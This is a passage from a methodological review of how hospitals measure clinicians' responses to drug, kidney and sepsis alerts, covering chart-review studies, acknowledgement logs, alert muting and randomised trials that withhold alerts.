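| **Inappropriate alert** | *Justifiable override.* Creatinine has changed only because the patient is on dialysis, and the doctor continues an antibiotic at the correct dose. | *Unintended adverse consequence.* The doctor stops the antibiotic, although the dialysis patient needs it. |

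Some cases are harder to classify. If the only antibiotic that will cure an infection also harms the kidneys, the alert is warranted, and so is the doctor's decision to continue the drug. Whether this counts as a successful alert or a justifiable override depends on the definition of "appropriate alert". The Riyadh reviewers counted an alert as appropriate if it followed the software's rules. They judged 80 percent of alerts and 79.5 percent of overrides appropriate, so in at least 59.5 percent of cases the alert and the override must both have been appropriate.

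HealthExec's news report *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* gives the main results of the Nashville trial of the framework. The reviewers judged 391 of 487 alerts appropriate, for a false positive rate of 20 percent. Prescribers initially overrode 400 alerts (82 percent), but within 24 hours they had changed or stopped 228 of the drugs (47 percent). If any change within 24 hours counts as acting on the alert, the override rate falls to 53 percent.

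The reviewers judged only 82 of the 487 responses inappropriate. Even if all 82 were cases of nonadherence, prescribers would have missed 21 percent of the necessary changes, assuming each of the 391 appropriate alerts required one. The initial override rate of 82 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often prescribers failed their patients.

It is less clear whether the alerts prompted the later changes. When prescribers changed a drug before the patient went home, the median delay was 13 hours. By then the prescriber might have seen a new blood result or spoken to a pharmacist. Reviewers can judge the change appropriate without knowing whether the prescriber read the alert.

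Reviewers' judgments of responses were also less reliable than their judgments of alerts. They agreed on 85 percent of the alerts and 78 percent of the responses. If each reviewer had called 17 percent of responses inappropriate, they would have agreed on 72 percent by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.22.

### Seoul: alerts that doctors only seemed to accept

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reviewed accepted alerts as well as overrides in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where warnings appear as passive text beside the order.

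The researchers chose 20 kinds of drug alert that doctors overrode frequently. From these they drew 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. An alert was classed as accepted if the order changed after it. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse independently reviewed all 382 alerts and settled disagreements by discussion.

Park and colleagues found that many doctors had removed an order after an alert and then entered the same one again. For example, a doctor might delete a dose of acetaminophen when the warning appears and prescribe the same dose an hour later. The log records this as an accepted alert, although the patient receives what the doctor first ordered. Park and colleagues counted the alert as an override if the patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours.

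On this definition, 355 of the 382 alerts (92.9 percent) were overrides. The group's earlier study at the hospital, which relied on logs alone, found a rate of 61.9 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study focused on frequently overridden alerts and the hospital had switched to a different drug database. But the 382 cases alone show that the log was unreliable. It classed 200 of them as overridden and 182 as accepted. Even if all 200 were overrides, at least 155 of the 182 (85 percent) must have been overrides too.

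Waiting longer before classifying responses to alerts changed the results in opposite directions. Many apparent overrides in Nashville counted as responses after a day, while most apparent acceptances in Seoul counted as overrides after two days.

A doctor who repeated an order may still have considered the warning. She may have deleted the prescription, checked the patient's kidney function and decided that the original dose was right. That would be an override, but close to the opposite of fatigue. Doctors may also have deleted some orders for reasons unrelated to the alert.

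The reviewers judged just 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3 percent) clinically relevant. They sorted the cases into categories adapted from the Nashville framework.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Overall, 92.4 percent of responses were appropriate, but doctors failed to respond properly to 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54 percent). Because so few alerts were relevant, reviewers who looked only at overrides would have found 340 of 355 (96 percent) appropriate.

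The problem would not have shown up in the logs either. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7 percent were relevant, compared with 7.7 percent of those logged as accepted, which would suggest that doctors could hardly tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. Based on the chart review, it appears that they acted on 46 percent of the relevant alerts and about 2 percent of the irrelevant ones, so they could distinguish between them to some extent.

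The missed share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36 and 70 percent, because only 28 alerts were relevant. The unusual way the researchers chose the sample adds further uncertainty. The reviewers also often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate.

Park and colleagues suggest that the misses could reflect a habit of overriding alerts, which doctors formed because so many were irrelevant. They also mention alerts that were too vague to help. Chart review cannot distinguish between these explanations, and because the alerts were passive, some doctors may never have noticed them.

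### Why reviewers reach different verdicts

Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0 to 95 percent. Differences in hospitals' software and patients probably do not explain all of this variation.

The Boston group's work suggests that the criteria matter too. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years as the outpatient study. The override rates were 60.0 and 60.2 percent, so the alerts probably overlapped heavily. Yet Poly and colleagues' table lists 68.2 percent of the overrides as appropriate in one study and 12 percent in the other.

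Renal alerts showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reported an override rate of 78.2 percent, close to the 78.0 percent in the wider outpatient study, but reviewers considered 29.4 percent of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12 percent in the wider study.

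Kappa was at least 0.84 in all three studies, so reviewers within each team applied their criteria consistently. However, a high kappa does not show that another team would have chosen the same criteria. Suppose a doctor overrides an interaction alert and writes that she will monitor the patient. One team might accept that as a justification, while another might accept it only if a blood test was later done. The reviewers within each team could agree perfectly, and the two teams could still report very different results.

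The ranking of alert types by how often their overrides are appropriate also varies between hospitals. In Boston, reviewers judged nearly all allergy overrides appropriate, but very few outpatient interaction overrides. In Riyadh, they judged 84 percent of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 62 percent for the standard allergy alert and 43 percent for a separate "new drug allergy" alert. A hospital that switched off its allergy alerts because of the Boston results could be making a serious mistake.

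Reviewers can also see what happened after the clinician's decision, such as whether the patient's kidneys failed two days later. If the criteria depend on later events, a sensible override can be classed as inappropriate because a colleague forgot to order a test. Reviewers may also miss information the clinician had, such as a phone call with a pharmacist that resolved the concern but was not recorded in the chart.

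Some evidence links the verdicts to real harm. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them with inappropriate overrides. The evidence would be stronger if the reviewers had not known about the harm when they judged the override, because a reviewer who has just read about a haemorrhage may be less willing to excuse the prescription that preceded it.

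Even careful judgments about whether overrides were appropriate do not measure fatigue directly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint literature review, found high override rates but no consistent measures of fatigue.

### Reviewing predictive alerts

A sepsis alert does not concern a single order, so reviewers would need criteria that cover antibiotics, a blood test, more frequent checks or a decision that the patient looks well.

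The alert itself is also harder to judge when it is predictive. A reviewer can check a drug interaction warning against the patient's medication list from the time it appeared, but a predictive alert concerns something that has not happened yet. The Riyadh standard, which judges an alert by whether it followed its own rules, would be useless because every alert above the threshold would pass.

Reviewers could instead ask whether the patient went on to develop sepsis, which they can check easily using diagnosis codes. But treatment can change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers before meeting the definition of sepsis, a reviewer who relies on the outcome would judge the alert false and the treatment unnecessary. The Nashville framework would then count a successful alert as an unintended adverse consequence.

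Knowing the outcome can also make a sound override look like a missed case. Reviewers could reduce both problems by reading the chart in stages. They would first read only what was in the record when the alert fired and decide whether the patient needed an action that the team had not yet taken. They would then read the next few hours of the record and judge the response before learning the outcome. They still would not know what the nurse saw at the bedside, but the diagnosis would not influence their judgment of whether the alert was needed.

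Because predictive alerts often repeat, reviewers would also need to see earlier alerts. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues propose a dashboard with one view of the alert and another of the patient, including the full history of alerts. A reviewer could then see whether a nurse had ignored a warning or had already examined the patient after an identical warning two hours earlier.

The main obstacle may be the amount of work. If 5 percent of alerts are needed, a sample the size of Seoul's would contain about 19 needed alerts. If clinicians missed around half of those, the estimate of the share missed would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 needed alerts, and reviewers would have to read some 1,900 charts to find them.

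Language models could make reviews on that scale cheaper. In an early experiment, Liu, Wright and colleagues gave ChatGPT summaries of the rules behind alerts and asked how to improve them (*Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, 2023). Clinicians then rated its suggestions alongside suggestions from people. Repairing an alert's logic is a different task from reading a patient's chart and deciding whether a doctor was right to override the alert.

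To test a model on that second task, researchers would compare its judgments with those of human reviewers on the same charts. They would also have to report how well the reviewers agreed with one another. If two clinicians reach a kappa of only 0.28, a model that agrees with either of them at that same level might be as good as a second reviewer, or both the model and the reviewer might be unreliable. Percent agreement would be an even worse measure, because a model that called every response appropriate would have matched the Seoul panel in 92.4 percent of cases while finding none of the 15 relevant alerts that doctors missed.

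## Acknowledgement: sepsis and deterioration alerts that went unanswered

Few hospitals have the resources to read 1,900 charts to find out how staff respond to a predictive alert. But their record systems already log acknowledgements, so a manager can calculate an acknowledgement rate in minutes. This rate can overstate or understate how often clinicians respond, because they may acknowledge an alert without acting on it or treat the patient without acknowledging the alert.

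### Clicks without action

Staff sometimes acknowledge an alert mainly to stop it. *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors* describes a system that alerted nurses when a surgical patient's vital signs stayed outside the normal range for ten minutes. The reading flashed on a display until someone acknowledged it. A nurse who did not respond got a reminder after 15 minutes, and after 30 minutes the alert went to the senior nurse in charge. With that much prompting, staff would probably acknowledge most alerts whether or not anyone went to see the patient.

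In *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort*, which covers a similar system, nurses responded to 58 of 78 alerts and also recorded what they did. They recorded "no action taken" for 13 of the 58 (22 percent) and found the patient well on review for another 10 (17 percent). A log of clicks alone would not have shown these differences. The alerts reported vital signs that were already abnormal instead of predicting an event, but a click on a predictive alert doesn't show what the clinician did either.

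Doctors may not act on an alert even when someone tells them about it. *The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records* covers 244 alerts about hospitalised children over five months. The attending physician heard about every alert, but only 29 (12 percent) led to an intervention. The share was 24 percent for alerts about catheter infections and 5.6 percent for alerts about neonatal sepsis and general deterioration. Judging whether the physicians were right not to intervene in the other cases would require a review of the charts.

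A steady acknowledgement rate can also hide a change in how staff respond. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) examines a children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. The unit's software adds up points for abnormal vital signs and, at 32 points, prompts the bedside nurse to answer seven questions. If the answers suggest sepsis, the system calls the team to a bedside huddle.

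Nurses completed questionnaires for 56 percent of alerts (503 of 895) over three months from November 2019, and for 58 percent (532 of 925) in the same months a year later. But the share of questionnaires that pointed to sepsis fell from 8 percent to about 2 percent. Nurses may have begun clicking through the questions without thinking about the child, which would be a sign of fatigue. However, the alerts in the second period came from only 140 children, compared with 406 in the first, so a few children with persistently abnormal vital signs may have set off many of them.

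The 56 percent is hard to interpret too. A nurse could choose "I need more time", which silenced the alert for 20 minutes. If she did this once and then completed the questionnaire, she had answered one alert out of two. More than half of the alerts were repeats. The form also had no option for a child who was already being treated for sepsis, so nurses sometimes could not answer honestly.

Some alerts needed no response. About 15 percent of alerts in the first period followed routine care such as breathing treatments. In one chart, a respiratory therapist had confirmed a heart rate of 531 while treating a child with a chest therapy vest.

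### Icons and text pages at the Mayo Clinic

Harrison (2017), in *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians*, compared two ways of delivering sepsis alerts in a medical intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Twelve of the unit's roughly 40 clinicians took part. The record system showed them a small coloured icon when it detected severe sepsis in a real patient. They also received up to three simulated sepsis alerts per shift as text pages. They were supposed to acknowledge both kinds of alert by email.

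| | Icon in the record system | Simulated text page |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 148 | 156 |
| Acknowledged | 5 (3%) | 80 (51%) |
| Clinicians who acknowledged at least one | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to acknowledgement | 274 minutes | 2 minutes |

Harrison concluded that alert fatigue, interruption, human error and information overload caused the low response to the icons. This conclusion rests on survey comments and an informal interview with only four clinicians. Three of the four were the only participants who had acknowledged any icons, so they were not typical of those who had ignored them.

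The difference in delivery may be a better explanation. The same clinicians received icons and pages over the same two weeks, so general alert fatigue should have reduced both rates. They could have become desensitized to the icon in particular, since the software had displayed it for about two months. But a page reaches clinicians wherever they are, while they see an icon only if they open the right program and look. Participants said that use of the program was uneven across the unit and that residents had little interest in it.

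Real alerts are also hard to compare with simulated ones because a simulated page required only a reply, while a real icon might concern a patient whom the clinician was busy treating. The 148 alerts also included green icons, which appear when the software detects that the team has completed the first package of sepsis treatment. Clinicians could also switch on an icon themselves if they suspected sepsis. Some of the unacknowledged alerts may therefore have concerned patients whose sepsis the team had already found or treated.

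The denominator also makes the acknowledgement rate for icons look worse. The 148 alerts came from only 28 patients, and the total probably counts the same alert once for each participant on duty. Shifts with any participants on duty had an average of 2.6. Counted this way, the acknowledgement rate would be only about 38 percent even if exactly one person had replied to every alert.

The median times cover only the alerts that clinicians answered, and nearly half of the pages got no reply. If unanswered pages count as slower than any reply, the median for all 156 pages is more than half an hour instead of two minutes. The 274-minute median for icons comes from five replies by three people, which is too few to tell much about speed.

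### Treatment before the alert

Staff at the University of Minnesota acknowledged few alerts, and the patients concerned were usually receiving attention already. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a pilot on a 30-bed unit using the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model that estimates a patient's risk of becoming seriously worse. Because the hospital was worried about alert fatigue, it used coloured icons in a patient list instead of pop-ups. When an icon appeared, the charge nurse, who supervises the unit's other nurses, was supposed to examine the patient and call for more help if necessary.

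The researchers compared the 111 days before the launch with the 111 days after it. Their main measure was the time between the alert and a provider's action. For the earlier period, they counted from when the patient's score would have triggered an alert.

| | Before launch | After launch | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high-risk score | 156 | 145 | – |
| Timing of provider's action | 469 minutes before the alert | 359 minutes before the alert | 0.96 |
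| Deaths | 10.3% | 13.1% | 0.56 |
| Length of stay | 15.7 days | 12.8 days | 0.23 |
| Transfers to intensive care | 8.3% | 6.2% | 0.63 |

The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the pilot was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. The death rates represent 16 deaths before the launch and 19 after.

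Charge nurses documented an acknowledgement in 18.6 percent of cases. This low rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because providers had typically acted about six hours before the alert, and a charge nurse who saw that treatment was under way had little reason to document anything. Charge nurses also acknowledged the alerts while providers treated the patients, so a missing acknowledgement does not show what the provider did.

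The number of alerts was probably not overwhelming either. The unit averaged 1.3 new high-risk patients a day, although each patient's icon could have stayed on display for some time. Most nurses said they would prefer interruptive alerts and a more prominent display. Nurses tired of interruptions would be unlikely to ask for more, so many may not have noticed the icons.

Still, a few patients may not have fit the typical timing, and their decline may have gone unnoticed. An order from six hours earlier might also have been for a different problem. To find out whether charge nurses missed important alerts, researchers would need the acknowledgement rate for patients whose care team had not yet acted.

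An alert can be useful even after treatment has begun. In the Michigan children's unit, 32 of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey said huddles usually came after the team had recognised sepsis and started treatment. Yet 17 of the 39 said the huddles led to changes in care. Researchers who classify every alert after the first antibiotic as unneeded would miss these changes.

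Clinicians also treat many patients without receiving an alert, and an acknowledgement log would not include this work. In the two county emergency departments covered by *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, no alert appeared in 3,180 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis. The study counted a visit as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic, so they must have suspected infection in all 3,180.

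Logs can also omit work on patients who do have alerts. Fixler and colleagues reported that the share of sepsis alerts followed by an action at Ochsner Health rose from 8.7 percent in March 2022 to 12.2 percent in September. They counted an action only when a nurse started a screening from the alert. If a nurse screened a patient before the alert appeared and then closed the alert, the log would show no action for it.

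Boussina and colleagues found contrary evidence in San Diego when they modelled the time to antibiotics for patients with sepsis. Their baseline was apparently the alerts that nurses closed without choosing a response. Compared with patients in that group, patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner if the nurse chose "will notify MD immediately", and 19 hours sooner if the nurse said treatment was already in progress. A missing acknowledgement may therefore have been a sign, for some patients, that staff were slow to recognise the sepsis.

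That comparison is imprecise because nurses left just 5.9 percent of alerts unanswered. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 20-hour difference runs from about 7.5 to 32 hours. Some of the patients may also have developed sepsis long after the alert. But with so few unanswered alerts, a hospital could review the patient's chart for each one.

### The 13 percent figure from Yale

The October 2026 commentary that attributed a 13 percent acknowledgement rate partly to fatigue did not name the health system. The rate matches one from Yale New Haven Health. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024) reports that the Epic Sepsis Model fired more than 140,000 times across Yale's hospitals in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13 percent of the alerts.

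AgileMD sells eCART, a rival tool that Yale adopted, and supported the webinar. Sepsis Alliance's *Evaluation and Implementation of AI Powered Solutions for Sepsis* (2024) lists the company's co-founder as moderator. Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale, presented the figure as part of the health system's experience. Yale does not appear to have published it separately, and the recap does not define "acknowledged".

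The recap contrasts the Epic alert's 13 percent acknowledgement rate with eCART, for which nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded how worried they were in more than 90 percent of patients with high scores. This comparison is unfair because the first figure is a share of alerts and the second is a share of patients. If the Epic alert fired an average of 7.7 times per patient and staff acknowledged one alert per patient, they would have acknowledged 13 percent of alerts while responding to every patient.

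The actual number of repeats at Yale is unknown, so that example shows only that similar behaviour could have produced both figures. Staff may well still have used eCART more. Yale built it into nurses' work and tracked whether they completed each step, which could have improved their response even if the two models were equally accurate.

Many of the Epic alerts may also have come too late to matter. At the same webinar, Patrick Lyons of Oregon Health & Science University said that in 85 percent of cases, clinicians begin treatment before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

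### How muting changes which alerts staff can answer

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score every 15 minutes, so a patient whose score stays high could set off dozens of alerts a day.

Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, which greatly reduced the number of alerts by keeping the first alert in each eight-hour period and removing any that followed. At all four health systems in their study, scores above the threshold were most common just after admission, so an early alert could easily block a later one.

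Suppose a patient arrives dehydrated at 2 p.m., develops an infection at around 6 p.m., and has a score above the threshold until 9 p.m. If the alert fires every hour, her nurse gets eight alerts. The nurse answers the one at 2 p.m., correctly finding no infection, and the one at 6 p.m., when the patient looks worse. The nurse's acknowledgement rate is 25 percent. With an eight-hour mute, the nurse gets only the 2 p.m. alert and answers it, so the rate is 100 percent. The mute improves the hospital's figures but suppresses the 6 p.m. alert, which could have helped the patient.

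Tuttle and colleagues found some evidence that this could happen. In their data, 13.6 percent of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 percent later. They measured the model's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score before sepsis than when no sepsis follows, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53. They attributed the drop to early false alerts suppressing later, more relevant ones.

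That drop may overstate the harm to patients. If the first alert is correct and staff act on it, muting the next one does not harm the patient, even though it removes a correct prediction. About 72 percent of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so an early alert would sometimes have been the one staff needed.

To see how muting affects their own figures, hospitals could keep logging muted alerts without displaying them. They could then check how many patients became septic during a mute and whether staff had acted before the next visible alert. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of muting for a change in how nurses respond to alerts.

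### Matching acknowledgements to other records

An acknowledgement log becomes more useful when researchers match it to the times of each patient's earlier treatment, new orders, bedside checks and clinical notes. The example below uses invented numbers to show how 100 alerts with an acknowledgement rate of 15 percent might look after such a match.

| What the other records show | Acknowledged | Not acknowledged |
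|---|---|---|
| Relevant treatment began before the alert | 4 | 55 |
| New order within three hours | 5 | 15 |
| Bedside check but no new order | 2 | 8 |
| None of these | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 85 |

Staff had not ignored 78 of the 85 unacknowledged alerts. Nobody seems to have followed up on the other seven, or on four of the alerts that were acknowledged. Reviewers looking for missed patients should start with these 11 alerts, which make up the "none of these" row.

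The result depends on how far back researchers look for earlier treatment. If the Minnesota researchers had looked back only two hours, they could have missed much of the care that providers had already given. A longer period would capture more of that care but could also include orders for unrelated problems. Researchers could report results for several periods, or have clinicians read a sample of the orders to see what they were for.

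Bedside checks are harder to find, but some produce a record. In the study of surgical patients with wearable sensors, nurses' most common response to an alert was to repeat the full set of observations (19 of 58 alerts). Vital signs recorded soon after an alert and outside the usual schedule would suggest that someone had gone to see the patient.

Notes are less dependable. The Michigan unit expected a note after every huddle, but only 44 percent of the doctors and nurse practitioners surveyed said they definitely or probably wrote one, so a missing note is poor evidence that nobody examined the child. Orders can overstate the response to alerts, because a doctor who orders a test after an alert might have ordered it anyway.

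Reviewers would still have to read the charts for the 11 remaining alerts to decide which were needed, and check that each had been on a screen long enough to read. If nurses who had recently received many alerts missed more of the needed ones, fatigue would be a plausible explanation. Eleven cases are too few to detect such a pattern, so the hospital would have to match thousands of alerts in the same way.

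## Alerts shown and alerts withheld: randomised trials

Researchers can estimate how many tests doctors would have ordered without an alert by hiding some of the alerts. They cannot get this estimate by matching logs to orders. The record system computes every alert but shows alerts only for randomly chosen patients or wards. Apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in whether staff saw the alerts, so orders in the group with hidden alerts show what clinicians do unprompted.

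action due to the alert = action rate when shown − action rate when silent

Suppose a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is, follows 40 percent of shown alerts and 35 percent of silent ones within three hours. Showing the alert accounts for 5 percentage points. Someone with only the log of shown alerts might credit the alert with all 40. The hospital has to show 20 alerts to get one extra test, and seven out of eight tests that follow a shown alert would have happened without the alert.

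The result depends on the time window. If an alert brings a test forward from four hours to two, it increases the number of tests done within three hours but not the number done within six. The difference is also net, because an alert can prompt some tests and deter others.

Hospitals seldom evaluate sepsis alerts in randomised trials. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, included 22 studies, only one of which was a prospective randomised trial.

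### Sepsis pages at Stanford

Stanford's hospital began a randomised trial on its wards in late 2014. The alert fired when a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and orders met criteria for severe sepsis, so it reported a present condition instead of predicting one. The system sent a text page to a specially trained crisis nurse and, for medical patients, to the treating doctors. They were supposed to go to the bedside and decide together what to do. The system showed the alert for 595 patients and withheld it for 528.

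| | Alert shown | Alert silent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic order within 3 hours | 35.0% | 36.7% | −1.7 |
| Lactate test ordered | 14.1% | 10.8% | +3.3 |
| Any intravenous fluids | 23.7% | 19.9% | +3.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care within 48 hours | 6.7% | 5.7% | +1.0 |
| Death in hospital within 30 days | 6.2% | 6.8% | −0.6 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For antibiotics, the main measure, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 4. The researchers had hoped for a rise of 4 points and planned to enrol 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee ended the randomisation early so that the alert could be used for every eligible patient.

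The alert could have helped only a small share of patients. Two-thirds of the patients in each group were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when it fired, and a chart review found that nearly 40 percent of alerts were false. If false alerts were equally common among treated and untreated patients, only about a fifth of alerts were for untreated patients with severe sepsis. Doctors would have treated some of those patients within three hours without the alert.

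The researchers also surveyed physicians, including 26 who had looked after a patient with severe sepsis confirmed by the chart review. Only two of the 26 gave the recommended volume of fluid. The most common reasons for not doing so were worry about overloading the patient with fluid (63 percent) and blood pressure not low enough to justify that much (54 percent). Some physicians may have thought of their reason afterwards, but these answers suggest disagreement with the guideline more than inattention to the page.

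### Kidney alerts at Yale

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial, with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Yale's health system. The alert again described a present condition. It popped up whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the chart of a patient whose creatinine had risen enough to indicate kidney injury. Once a provider had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, that provider did not see the pop-up again for 48 hours.

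This muting is a reason to compare patients rather than individual alerts. Nobody can respond to a silent alert, so it would presumably keep firing each time someone opened the chart, and the silent group would have more alerts per patient. The table counts each patient once. The differences are adjusted for hospital, so some do not equal one group's figure minus the other's.

| Action | Alert shown | Alert silent | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
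|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.2) |
| Urinalysis within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Creatinine measured again within 28 hours | 87.2% | 85.2% | 1.8 (0.1 to 3.6) |
| Given an anti-inflammatory drug that can harm the kidneys, within 24 hours | 4.7% | 5.6% | −1.0 (−2.0 to 0.1) |
| Kidney injury documented by the end of the stay | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 (4.6 to 9.3) |

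The alert accounted for about a tenth of the fluid orders that followed it and only 2 percent of the repeat creatinine tests. Its largest effect was on documentation, perhaps because providers could add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list from the pop-up.

At least some providers must have read the alerts, since their behaviour changed, but the trial cannot show how many ignored them. Alerts for a typical patient reached seven providers. If one ordered a urinalysis and the other six closed the pop-up unread, the patient still counts as having had the test. A provider who read every alert but would have acted the same way without them adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

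Showing the alert did not benefit patients overall. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients whose alert was shown had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9 percent of those whose alert was silent. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients died when the alert was shown, compared with 8.6 percent when it was silent. Wilson and colleagues thought chance was an unlikely explanation but treated the finding as a hypothesis because it came from a secondary analysis. If the harm was real, a higher response rate to this alert would not necessarily have been good.

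### What a null result leaves open

An alert improves care only when the patient would otherwise have gone without something and the alert leads a clinician to provide it. Let *u* be the share of alerts for patients who need an action and would not get it in time without the alert. Let *r* be the share of those patients for whom the alert leads someone to act. If the alert neither prompts unneeded actions nor deters needed ones:

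action due to the alert = *u* × *r*

A trial that reports only the 5 points in the lactate example cannot show whether they came from *u* = 10 percent and *r* = 50 percent or from *u* = 50 percent and *r* = 10 percent. In the second case, staff do not respond to nine in ten of the alerts that could have made a difference, and it is reasonable to suspect fatigue.

Chart review of the silent group could estimate *u*, the percentage of patients who needed a lactate test but did not get one within three hours. In the example, 65 of every 100 patients with silent alerts had no test in that time. If reviewers judged that 10 of the 65 had needed one, *u* would be 10 percent; if they judged that 50 had, it would be 50 percent. Some of the extra tests in the shown group may have gone to patients who did not need them, so reviewers would have to assess that group in the same way, without knowing which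 group each patient was in.

Hospitals can also raise *u* by changing when the alert fires. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested pages sent to clinicians only when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of not getting the full three-hour treatment bundle. Both orders for the recommended care and its delivery rose significantly. Clinicians can evidently respond to sepsis pages about care still to be done. But doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, and many patients' cultures grew nothing, so some of the missing treatment was probably unneeded. The trial was too small to show whether the extra care saved lives.

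A low *r* would not prove fatigue either. At one academic health system, an alert that offered a short lesson on sepsis care fired more than 30,000 times during a randomised trial. Clinicians opened the lesson 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner. But a doctor with a sick patient may have no time for a lesson, even if she has seen few alerts that day.

Trials that measure only patients' outcomes are still harder to interpret, because staff may act on an alert without helping the patient. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a kidney alert combined with a package of recommended care in 2,208 patients. Staff diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidney function did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled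 13 studies. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less progression of kidney injury, but not with a lower risk of death. Anyone who looked only at deaths might wrongly conclude that clinicians had ignored the alerts.

In an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, kidney alerts changed neither care nor outcomes. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the 1,201 patients with alerts and the 1,192 without had similar numbers of kidney consultations, harmful drugs and creatinine tests. Doctors may have ignored the alert, or they may already have been doing what they thought worthwhile.

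Predictive alerts can produce the same ambiguity. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues in which two machine-learning models triggered an alert for septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by sepsis. Sites introduced the alert in random order. The share of patients who received early sepsis treatment was almost the same with and without it (39.0 and 38.9 percent), and neither the time to antibiotics nor the rate of shock changed materially. A trial that counts only treatment, like an alert log, would not show whether a clinician had examined the patient and sensibly decided to wait.

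### Looking for fatigue within a trial

If clinicians tire of an alert during a trial, its effect on what they do should shrink. The effect could also shrink because they learn from the alert and begin to treat the silent group better. Tracking each group's rate separately helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose clinicians initially test lactate after 40 percent of shown alerts and 35 percent of silent ones. If both rates are 40 percent a year later, clinicians have probably learned to test without prompting. If both are 35 percent, they have stopped responding to the alert, through either fatigue or a justified loss of trust.

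Wilson and colleagues tested whether the effect of the kidney alert changed over time, mainly because they were concerned about learning, and found no sign of a change (*P* = 0.90). However, they tested the combined measure of death, dialysis and worsening injury, on which the alert had no overall effect, so there was little benefit for fatigue to reduce. They did not report the same test for fluid orders or urinalyses, where a weaker response could have shown up.

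Even a trial of that size might have missed a fall in the effect. The effect on urinalysis was 1.9 points, with a margin of error of 1.8. Comparing two equal halves of the trial would have given a margin of about 3.6 points for the difference between them, so a fall from 3.8 points to zero would have been barely detectable.

Another test would be to compare clinicians who receive few alerts with those who receive many. Wilson and colleagues found that the burden of other alerts, such as those for sepsis and drug interactions, did not explain the apparent harm at the non-teaching hospitals. Their analysis concerned patients' outcomes, so it does not show whether providers with many other alerts were less likely to order a urinalysis when the kidney alert appeared. The Stanford researchers reported neither comparison.

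Randomising patients also limits what a trial can show about fatigue, because the same clinicians look after both groups and are equally tired of alerts when they treat either. The trial measures the effect of showing an alert for one more patient at the existing level of fatigue, but not what caused that level. It also withholds roughly half of the alerts it is testing, so clinicians might respond less well after the trial, when the hospital shows every alert.

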